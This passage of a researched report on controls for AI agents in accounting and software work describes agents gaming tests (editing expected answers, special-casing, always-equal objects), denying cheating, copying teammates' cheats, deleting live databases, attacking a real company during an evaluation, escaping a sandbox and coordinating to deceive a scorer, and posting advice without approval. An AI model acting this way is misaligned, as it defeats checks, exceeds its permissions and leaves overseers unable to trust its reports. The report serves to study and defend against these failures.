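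Limits also delay legitimate payments. If Hartwell offers a 2% discount for payment within ten days and no one approves the $18,400 payment in time, the furniture maker loses the $368 discount.

The accounting or payment system should enforce these limits, because an agent may not follow a limit that appears only in its instructions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that putting the company's policy in the prompt reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The rate ranged from 25% to 85% across models, and agents made errors in 5.7% of safe cases.

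Gong and colleagues built a prototype in which the agent can only propose a payment, not approve it. A separate program checks the proposal against the firm's rules and issues a single-use authorization for that exact amount and recipient, which the payment system then checks. If the agent changes the bank account after approval, the authorization no longer matches the payment.

Gong and colleagues tested the prototype with 36 unauthorized transactions, such as excessive amounts, substituted recipients and expired authority. The separate control stopped all 36. A setup that gave the agent direct access to payments stopped none, and one with checks in the same software layer that ran the agent stopped 16. All three setups accepted the eight legitimate transactions. The test used invented cases and no live AI model, and Gong and colleagues say they expected perfect scores for mandatory checks.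 The test therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how many losses it would prevent at a real firm.

The rules can also send unusual cases to a person. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes a trading system that automatically clears trades that follow the rules. If a trade breaks a rule and the submitter requests an exception, the system holds the trade until someone else with the right authority approves it.

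Having people approve every invoice is expensive. At two minutes each, 10,000 invoices a month would take 333 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. If only 300 need approval, because they are large or involve a new bank account, the work falls to 10 hours. This saves money and protects the firm only if the rules flag the right 300 and the reviewer notices what is wrong with them.

A strict external control can also stop the whole process. Gong and colleagues want the system to block payments whenever it can't verify an important fact, so an outage in the control program could leave suppliers unpaid. They advise firms to set up a manual procedure in advance, with its own approvals and records, so that staff don't invent a way around the controls during an outage.

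### Rules about sequences of actions

These controls may not catch three agents that each take a permitted step toward a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that give the probability that an action would break a policy, based on the agent's identity, what it has done so far in the task, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what other agents have done.

For the furniture maker, one such rule could block any payment to a supplier whose bank account has changed since the last payment, unless a person has confirmed the change by phone. A new supplier's first account would count as a change. The rule would work whether one agent or three handled the invoice, because it depends on the supplier record's history, not on how permissions are divided.

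When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine them with the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where each p is the probability of breaking one rule. For example, probabilities of 10% and 20% give a combined risk of 28%. The formula assumes that violations are independent, the same assumption that fails for two agents on one model. The assumption matters less here because most useful rules either allow or block an action, and one blocking rule brings the combined risk to 100%.

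*Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a method that checks all the agents' proposed actions together and permits only combinations that respect approval chains, segregation of duties and the required order of steps. There is little direct evidence from finance on how much such rules help. In the radiology study, adding fixed rules and an AI checker to ordinary permissions reduced serious errors by 5 to 7 percentage points, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

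Checking each step should take little computing time, because the system can keep a short summary of past events instead of rereading the whole history. Connecting the firm's software is likely to be harder. The purchasing, accounting and banking systems need to report to one place and use the same identifier for each transaction, as PwC recommends. If the purchasing system doesn't report a change of bank account, the payment rule can't act on it.

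The check also has to happen before the action. Some suppliers of agents provide only logs, which let a firm discover a bad payment but not stop it. And someone has to think of each rule in advance. In PwC's example, a rule that held commissions until all the service costs had arrived would probably have prevented most of the 87 losses, but nobody had written it. A firm with sequence rules would still need people to look for patterns that the rules don't cover, as people did in that case by analyzing margins manually.

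## What goes wrong when agents write and run software tests?

Payment limits and approval rules protect a firm only if its accounting software applies them correctly, and firms check this by testing the software. Testing is therefore itself a control, part of the IT general controls over program changes. If a test passes when it should fail, a faulty program can go into use, and people and other programs may use its wrong figures without detecting the error.

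Suppose the furniture maker that buys oak from Hartwell Timber has a program that works out how much to pay each supplier. Hartwell gives a 2% discount for payment within ten days:

```python
def amount_due(total, days):
    if days < 10:
        return total * 0.98
    return total
```

The programmer typed "less than 10" instead of "10 or less", so an invoice paid on the tenth day gets no discount. On an $18,400 invoice, the firm overpays by $368. Matching the invoice to the order and the delivery wouldn't reveal this, because all three agree on $18,400. A one-line test would:

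```python
assert amount_due(18400, 10) == 18032
```

The word `assert` makes the test fail unless the statement after it is true. Here the program returns 18,400, so the test fails and the programmer learns about the mistake. The correct fix is to change `<` to `<=`.

### Getting a pass without fixing the program

An agent with instructions to make the tests pass has easier options. It can change the expected answer in the test:

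```python
assert amount_due(18400, 10) == 18400
```

Or it can leave the test alone and add a special case to the program:

```python
if total == 18400 and days == 10:
    return 18032
```

Either way, the test passes and the mistake remains. The firm would still overpay by $1,000 on a $50,000 invoice paid on the tenth day.

AI researchers call this reward hacking: satisfying a check while defeating its purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes two subtler methods. Some agents wrote programs that returned a special object instead of a number, and the object counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with. Others wrote programs that counted how often the test had called them and gave a different answer each time. A reviewer who looks only for edited test files would miss both methods.

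Editing a test is sometimes right, so a firm can't treat every edited test as cheating. If Hartwell raises its discount to 3%, for example, the old test is out of date and someone has to change it.

### The same misunderstanding in the program and the test

A test can also be wrong when the agent is trying to do the job properly. Suppose Hartwell's contract counts the ten days from delivery, but the model counts them from the invoice date. It writes both the program and the test:

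```python
def gets_discount(invoiced, delivered, paid):
    return paid - invoiced <= 10

assert gets_discount(invoiced=1, delivered=5, paid=12) == False
```

The invoice is dated day 1, the oak arrives on day 5 and the firm pays on day 12. That is seven days after delivery, so the firm should get the discount. The program returns `False`, but the test passes because it also expects `False`.

This test also makes the mistake harder to correct. If a programmer later changes the program to count from delivery, the test will fail. An agent that has to fix the failure may then change the program back.

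An AI-written test may repeat the mistake in the program it checks. The experiments on pairs of agents described in the previous section suggest that this risk is real, since two agents running on the same model often failed at the same tasks. But those experiments didn't measure software tests, so it is unclear how often this happens. The problem is probably worst when the requirements are ambiguous, as they often are in contracts and tax rules.

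### Tests that reach live systems

Many tests erase a practice database before each run so that every run starts from the same point. The danger is in how the test finds that database:

```python
database = os.environ.get("TEST_DATABASE", "live-ledger")
connect(database).execute("DELETE FROM invoices")
```

The first line of a test looks up the address of the practice database and uses the live ledger if no address is set. The programmer who wrote the test set the address long ago and has never had a problem, but an agent that runs the test in a fresh environment, where the address is missing, deletes the firm's real invoices.

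People make this mistake too, but an agent may start many fresh environments in a day, and it can run the second line before anyone has read the first.

### How often agents cheat

*ImpossibleBench*, from October 2025, measured cheating by giving agents tests they could not pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written requirements. In one task, the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. They were told not to modify any tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

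In tasks with realistic, multi-file software, GPT-5 cheated on 76% when one test expected a wrong answer and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on 2.9% of short programming puzzles where one test expected a wrong answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. These models are all now out of date, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

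The 54% applies only to tasks where a test conflicts with the requirements, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 would have cheated on ordinary work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 program changes a month, and in 20 of them a test conflicts with the requirements. If it cheats on half of those 20, the firm gets ten false passes, or 1% of all changes. The number of false passes depends as much on how many bad tests the firm has as on how often the model cheats.

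Newer figures show that cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheated to complete "ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

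The order of the best models is uncertain. For example, the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst is much too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These scenarios only partly resemble software testing. Faisal reports that they cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan counts three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Only the first resembles changing a test. In one example of cheating, which involved no test, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A firm could reasonably use the tracker to rule out the worst models, but not to estimate how many of its own tests an agent will falsify.

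Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Agents that work in teams can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

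Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A firm whose coding agents share a record of past attempts should therefore remove rejected cheats from the record, because a warning may not be enough to stop agents from copying them.

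Reports from ordinary users are weak evidence of how common test tampering is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labeled 45 of them as test tampering and 622 as destructive actions, but nobody has verified that the events happened. People usually notice when an agent deletes their files but may never notice a changed test, so the true ratio of test tampering to destructive actions could be very different.

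### Coding agents that damaged live systems

The best-known incidents involve agents that write or repair software, or advise the people who do. None of the three incidents below involved an agent whose job was to test software, but they show what can happen when an agent has access to live systems.

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while working for Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, during a 12-day coding experiment. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually. The agent may have invented its answer or not known what was possible.

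Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Separating the databases addresses the cause directly, because an agent doing development work should not have had access to the live data.

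Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use, and it chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

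Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the disruption. According to The Decoder, the company also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper about a second incident with another AI tool, but Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS.

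The two accounts of the December disruption differ, but they agree that the permissions were too broad. AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the Financial Times is right about the missing approval, an internal agent's work was checked less than a human engineer's normally would be.

AI had a smaller role in the outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. On March 2, the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders. An outage on March 5 led to another 6.3 million lost orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the March 5 outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices.

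Amazon said none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code. Only one involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which outage this was, so the lost orders can't be used to measure the damage done by AI.

Amazon reportedly responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says Amazon also added senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The reported reset and the denial can both be true, because a rule for every change to a critical system covers AI-assisted changes without singling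 them out.

### An AI security test that reached real companies

In August 2026, *AI Test Targeted Real Companies After Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) reported on a security test that had gone wrong. Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates AI models, was testing Anthropic's models as agents. Each agent had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information, a task much like the security tests that firms run on their own software.

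Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company instead of its practice target. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's address. According to the instructions, the test machines had no internet access, but they did. The model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it. It extracted passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason.

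Two other tests went wrong, though neither involved a shared name. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the other, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The accounts differ on whether the models were meant to have internet access. Freestone describes models with "permitted internet access" that went beyond the intended scope of the tests. Anthropic says the access was unintended and resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular. A misunderstanding would explain both accounts if each company assumed something different about who was responsible for the connection.

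Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of the problem, and promised more monitoring and stricter checks on its vendors. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The facts mostly support that conclusion, at least for the runs in which the model had no good evidence that its targets were real, though Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in reaching it. Anthropic had reached two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

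No well-known incident seems to involve an agent writing or running ordinary software tests. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe. A test that wrongly passes leaves a fault in the software, and when the fault causes trouble months later, people may investigate the program without checking who changed the test.

### Tests that agents can't edit or see

The simplest protection against test tampering is to let the coding agent read the tests but not change them. Zhong and colleagues found that this preserved legitimate performance and worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. An agent with read-only access can still add a special case to the program to pass a test, and someone else has to update the tests when the requirements change.

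Hidden tests work much better against special cases. If the agent writes a special case for the $18,400 test it can see, that code will fail a hidden test for a $50,000 invoice paid on the tenth day. Hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero in *ImpossibleBench*, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. A firm can avoid some of that loss by showing the agent most of the tests and keeping a few hidden for a final check.

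Hidden tests need to be kept out of the agent's reach. CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating AI models, has found that agents can use their tools to cheat. One way is to find information that the evaluators didn't intend them to have, which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, calls solution contamination. A company's agent might find the hidden tests in an old copy of the project, or work out their contents from repeated failure messages.

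Zhong and colleagues also measured some cheaper changes:

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short puzzles, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Multi-file software, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| A way to hand the task to a person | Multi-file software, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to hand the task to a person | Multi-file software, o3 | 49% | 12% |
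| One attempt instead of several | Multi-file software, average of all models | 38% | 33% |

Letting the agent give up is the most useful of these for realistic work. It takes almost no effort to set up, although the benefit was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. The firm needs someone to take over the tasks that agents hand back, or staff will soon be tempted to remove the option.

None of this helps when the program and the test share a misunderstanding. In that case, the expected answers have to come from someone who hasn't seen the program. An accountant could take a dozen real invoices, work out the correct payments from the contracts and give the results to the testing team. Having a different model write the tests may help somewhat, but if it sees only the same ambiguous summary of the contract, it may well make the same mistake.

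Programmers also use mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking a program to see whether any test fails. If changing `<=` to `<` causes no failure, the tests wouldn't catch that mistake. But mutation testing can't show whether the tests expect the right answers. If someone corrected the invoice-date program to count from delivery, its test would fail, and that failure would count in the test's favor.

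A firm can test whether its own agent cheats by leaving a file of expected answers where the agent can open it, telling the agent not to, and recording whether it does. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a similar method, building detectable opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that software can identify cheating without a human or AI judge.

### Separate environments for testing

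The programmer should remove the fallback address from the test that deleted the live invoices, so that the test stops when nobody has set up a practice database. The firm should also make sure that the account running the tests has no password for the live ledger and no network route to it. The second change matters more, because an agent that can edit the test can restore the fallback address.

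A practice company also needs a web address that no real website can have, such as one ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. This would probably have prevented the attack on Irregular's accidental target, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Blocking internet access would have been the better safeguard. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

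Isolation can fail even when nobody has left a connection open. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Most companies don't run tests that ask agents to find security flaws, so their risk is much lower. Companies that do run them should monitor the environment as well as isolate it.

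A practice environment can also be too easy. ICAEW recounts that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tested an e-mail agent on a dummy inbox before giving it access to her real one. The real inbox was so large that the agent lost its instruction to confirm before acting and began deleting her messages. Similarly, a payment program that works on 50 practice invoices may fail on 10,000 real ones. Firms therefore need to test with realistic volumes of data, with bank details and personal information removed if the data come from real records.

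### Independent approval of changes

Segregation of duties applies to software as well as payments. The agent that writes a change shouldn't be able to approve or deploy it, and neither should another agent working through the same account. AWS's peer review for access to live systems follows this rule, and would be just as sensible if no AI had been involved.

Reviewing every change takes a lot of time, so firms could focus on changes that affect tests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a month, and 60 of them edit, skip or delete an existing test. At five minutes each, a person could review all 60 in five hours, checking whether the requirements had really changed. Special cases are harder to find because they are in the program itself. Software can help by searching for numbers that appear in both the program and its tests, such as 18,400.

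AI reviewers catch some of the rest. In *ImpossibleBench*, they detected 86% to 89% of cheating attempts on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on realistic software. AI review is useful as an extra check, but it would be a poor substitute for human approval when the program calculates payments or feeds the ledger.

The approver also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. An approver who reads "All 214 tests pass" in an agent's summary can't tell that there were 216 tests the day before. The count should come from the system that ran the tests, together with a list of every test the agent changed, skipped or removed.

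## Do human reviewers catch agents' errors?

Many firms rely on human review to catch their agents' mistakes, but the term can mean several different things. Suppose an agent keeping the furniture maker's books records a $6,000 payment for a year of design software as a June expense. It should have spread the cost over 12 months, at $500 a month.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer does | Would it catch the $6,000 error? |
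|---|---|---|
| Redoing the work | Works out the entry from the invoice, then compares it with the agent's | Yes, if the reviewer knows the accounting rule |
| Checking a sample | Redoes a few entries chosen at random | Only if this entry is in the sample |
| Handling exceptions | Looks only at entries that software flags | Only if a rule flags it, and a rule for entries above $10,000 would not |
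| Clicking approve | Reads the agent's summary and accepts or rejects it | Probably not, because "Design software, $6,000" looks normal |

A reviewer who checks only the agent's entries can't find a bill that the agent failed to record. To find it, someone has to start from an outside record, such as the supplier's statement, and look for each item in the ledger.

Redoing the work catches the most errors, but it takes the most time and could use up most of the time the agent saves. Respondents to the ISACA poll who said that people approve most AI-generated actions beforehand could have meant anything from redoing the work to clicking a button once.

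### The survey behind the 84% and the 26%

Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, published the survey in which over a quarter of executives reported AI errors reaching the board or outsiders. The survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them C-level executives, plus 367 institutional investors, according to Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). They responded in May, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

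According to Gaetano, executives were asked how confident they were in the accuracy of AI outputs in an annual report, even without human review. Some 45% were very confident and 39% somewhat confident, or 84% in total. But 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or the board.

Workiva's press release only paraphrases both questions, and at least one reporter understood the 26% differently. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that the audits had caught the errors before they reached anyone outside. This is probably a mistake, because Workiva's headline and FM magazine's account both contradict it.

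At least 10% of executives must have given both answers, because 84% and 26% add up to 110%. The answers don't necessarily conflict, since someone who is "somewhat confident" may well expect a few errors. The 26% leaves out firms whose auditors never looked for AI errors, and includes errors that reached the board but went no further. Most importantly, it doesn't measure how well human review works, because it doesn't show whether a person had reviewed the faulty output first.

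*AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five of 3,221 executives at large organizations said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. The wording matters, because this could include cases where managers told the board about a problem, as they should. In Workiva's survey, the errors themselves reached the board.

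Executives seem to trust AI more than practitioners do. In Workiva's survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident, compared with 76% of practitioners. Workiva sells agents that need human sign-off before they act on regulated tasks (Knight, 2026, *Workiva bets on trust as AI agents enter financial reporting*), so it has an interest in the subject. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports on a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to do so. Executives usually decide how much review to pay for, so their confidence could lead them to fund too little.

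### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as an agent's suggestion to charge the $6,000 to June. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

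*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to accounting work. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online and showed them tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the incorrect figures.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could catch only by applying the definitions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In accounting, people seem to be worst at catching the kind of error that agents make most. In the benchmarks, agents usually got the amounts right and more often made errors of judgment, such as choosing the wrong account.

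People who were skeptical of AI did better, mainly because they missed fewer errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75. Participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68% compared with 66%).

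The participants were not accountants and had no job or reputation at stake. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the 31% reflects both automation bias and how hard the rules were.

Professionals may do better on their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks that fit their jobs. Other studies of experts under similar conditions did find bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

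But expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

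### Too much distrust

People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. Automation bias occurred in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

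The order of the steps may explain part of this result. People who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, but an accountant reviewing an agent's draft usually sees the agent's answer first. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it doesn't show how often people fail to notice that the AI left something out.

There is less evidence on accountants and auditors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for accountants who work with AI. It draws on research into reducing overreliance, but leaves open whether the methods will work equally well in professional accounting. Finance departments most need to know how many of an accounting agent's errors working accountants catch, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures this.

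Reviewers who distrust an agent can create extra work by rejecting correct entries. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 monthly entries are wrong, and a reviewer checks every entry and rejects 5% of the correct ones. Staff would have to recheck 495 correct entries, almost five times the number of errors. Managers might then tell the reviewer to reject fewer entries, which would let more errors through.

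### How often people approve agents' requests

Coding agents provide the best data on approvals because they often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some probably just want a different design, but users do seem to read the plans.

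Anthropic also tested attention directly in an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

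An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so also requiring them to approve every command would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. The 13.6% may well be too low for engineers protecting their own company's systems, though this probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

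Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users were not randomly assigned to the two groups and an AI model graded the harm.

Finance departments could have controllers review an agent's plan instead of each permission request. For example, an agent could ask the controller once how to treat annual subscriptions, rather than ask for approval of 200 subscription entries one by one. The controller is more likely to think carefully about one accounting question than about each of 200 nearly identical entries. But one bad answer would affect all 200 entries, so someone should also check a few of them.

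Some firms are using AI to check AI outputs. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, calls the practice "an accident waiting to happen". Anthropic's experiment suggests AI checking can work well for clearly dangerous commands. It may work much worse for accounting judgments, where a second model could easily make the same mistake as the first.

### When a Meta employee followed an agent's advice

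An agent can cause harm through a person even when it can't change the system itself. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, describes a 2026 example at Meta. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

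*Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (Mann) reports that Meta confirmed the incident to The Information, which first reported it. A spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot, and that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

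Meta is right that a person made the change, but the agent also acted when it posted without approval, and this removed a chance for the first engineer to notice the mistake. The second person then appears to have made an error of commission. The disclaimer showed where the advice came from but gave that person no way to check it.

In its reply, Meta treats the employee as the control that failed. It would be safer to assume that some employees will follow bad advice and to require a second person's approval for changes to data access, much as AWS did for changes to live systems after its own disruption. That person would need to check who would gain access, because rereading the agent's advice could lead to the same mistake.

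### How many errors a sample can find

Suppose again that 100 of an agent's 10,000 monthly entries are wrong. A random sample of 200 entries will contain two of the errors on average, and about 13% of the time it will contain none. If the sample contains two and the reviewer finds and corrects both, 98 errors remain in the ledger.

If the errors are like the rule-based ones in Beck's experiment, and the reviewer catches 31% of them, the reviewer will find no errors in more than half of all months. A manager who sees several clean checks in a row might conclude that the agent no longer needs reviewing.

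A random sample is more useful for estimating the error rate than for correcting the ledger. If reviewers find two errors in a sample of 200 entries, the estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%, or roughly 10 to 360 wrong entries a month. Auditors also use samples when they test controls.

Finding one error can help a reviewer find others with the same cause. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are annual subscriptions charged to a single month. A random sample of 200 has about a 70% chance of containing at least one of them. If it contains one, and the reviewer recognizes the cause and searches for every other subscription, the firm can correct all 60, but 59 remain if the reviewer corrects only the sampled entry.

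Risk-based selection means choosing the entries that are most likely to be wrong or that could do the most damage. For example, software could flag new suppliers, rarely used accounts, large amounts and contracts that cover more than one month. Suppose it flags 500 entries that contain 60 of the 100 errors. The table below uses Beck's best and worst catch rates to illustrate how much a reviewer's skill matters.

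| Entries reviewed | Time at two minutes each | Errors among them | Found at 82% | Found at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 7 hours | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 of the 500 flagged | 7 hours | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| All 500 flagged | 17 hours | 60 | 49 | 19 |
| All 10,000 | 333 hours | 100 | 82 | 31 |

In the same seven hours, a reviewer who chooses from the flagged entries finds 12 times as many errors. The reviewer's skill also matters a lot. Someone who catches 82% of errors finds more in the 500 flagged entries than someone who catches 31% would find in all 10,000.

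These gains depend on how well the rules pick out errors. If the flagged entries were no more likely than the others to be wrong, the 500 would contain only about five errors. And if nobody looks at the other 9,500, the firm won't learn about new types of error that the rules don't cover. Reviewers could sensibly spend most of their time on flagged entries and some on a random sample of the rest.

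Flagging entries based on the agent's own confidence is risky. Muse Spark concluded that the law firm's ledger needed no dollar adjustment, so a rule that flagged only entries the agent was unsure about might have missed the $23,500. The firm's software should apply at least some rules that don't depend on the agent's judgment.

### When review works

Reviewers need evidence from sources other than the agent. In the law firm's case, the model's explanation wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the evidence was in an addendum that the model hadn't opened. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that a fluent explanation may contain unsupported claims, and argues that professional reviewers need evidence they can inspect.

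*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An agent that links to the relevant line of a contract is therefore probably more helpful than one that writes a long, persuasive explanation of it.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces overreliance. The accounting software could hide the agent's choice of account until the reviewer has chosen one. This takes longer, and it can backfire if reviewers become attached to their own mistakes or start choosing the first account on the list. A firm should probably reserve it for entries where a mistake would be expensive.

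Reviewers also need enough time. If the furniture maker flags 300 invoices and gives someone four hours to review them, that leaves 48 seconds for each, including the time to open the documents. But more time doesn't guarantee better work. Participants in Beck's experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on each screen, and took about as long on those they got wrong as on those they got right. After accounting for other differences between participants, those who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

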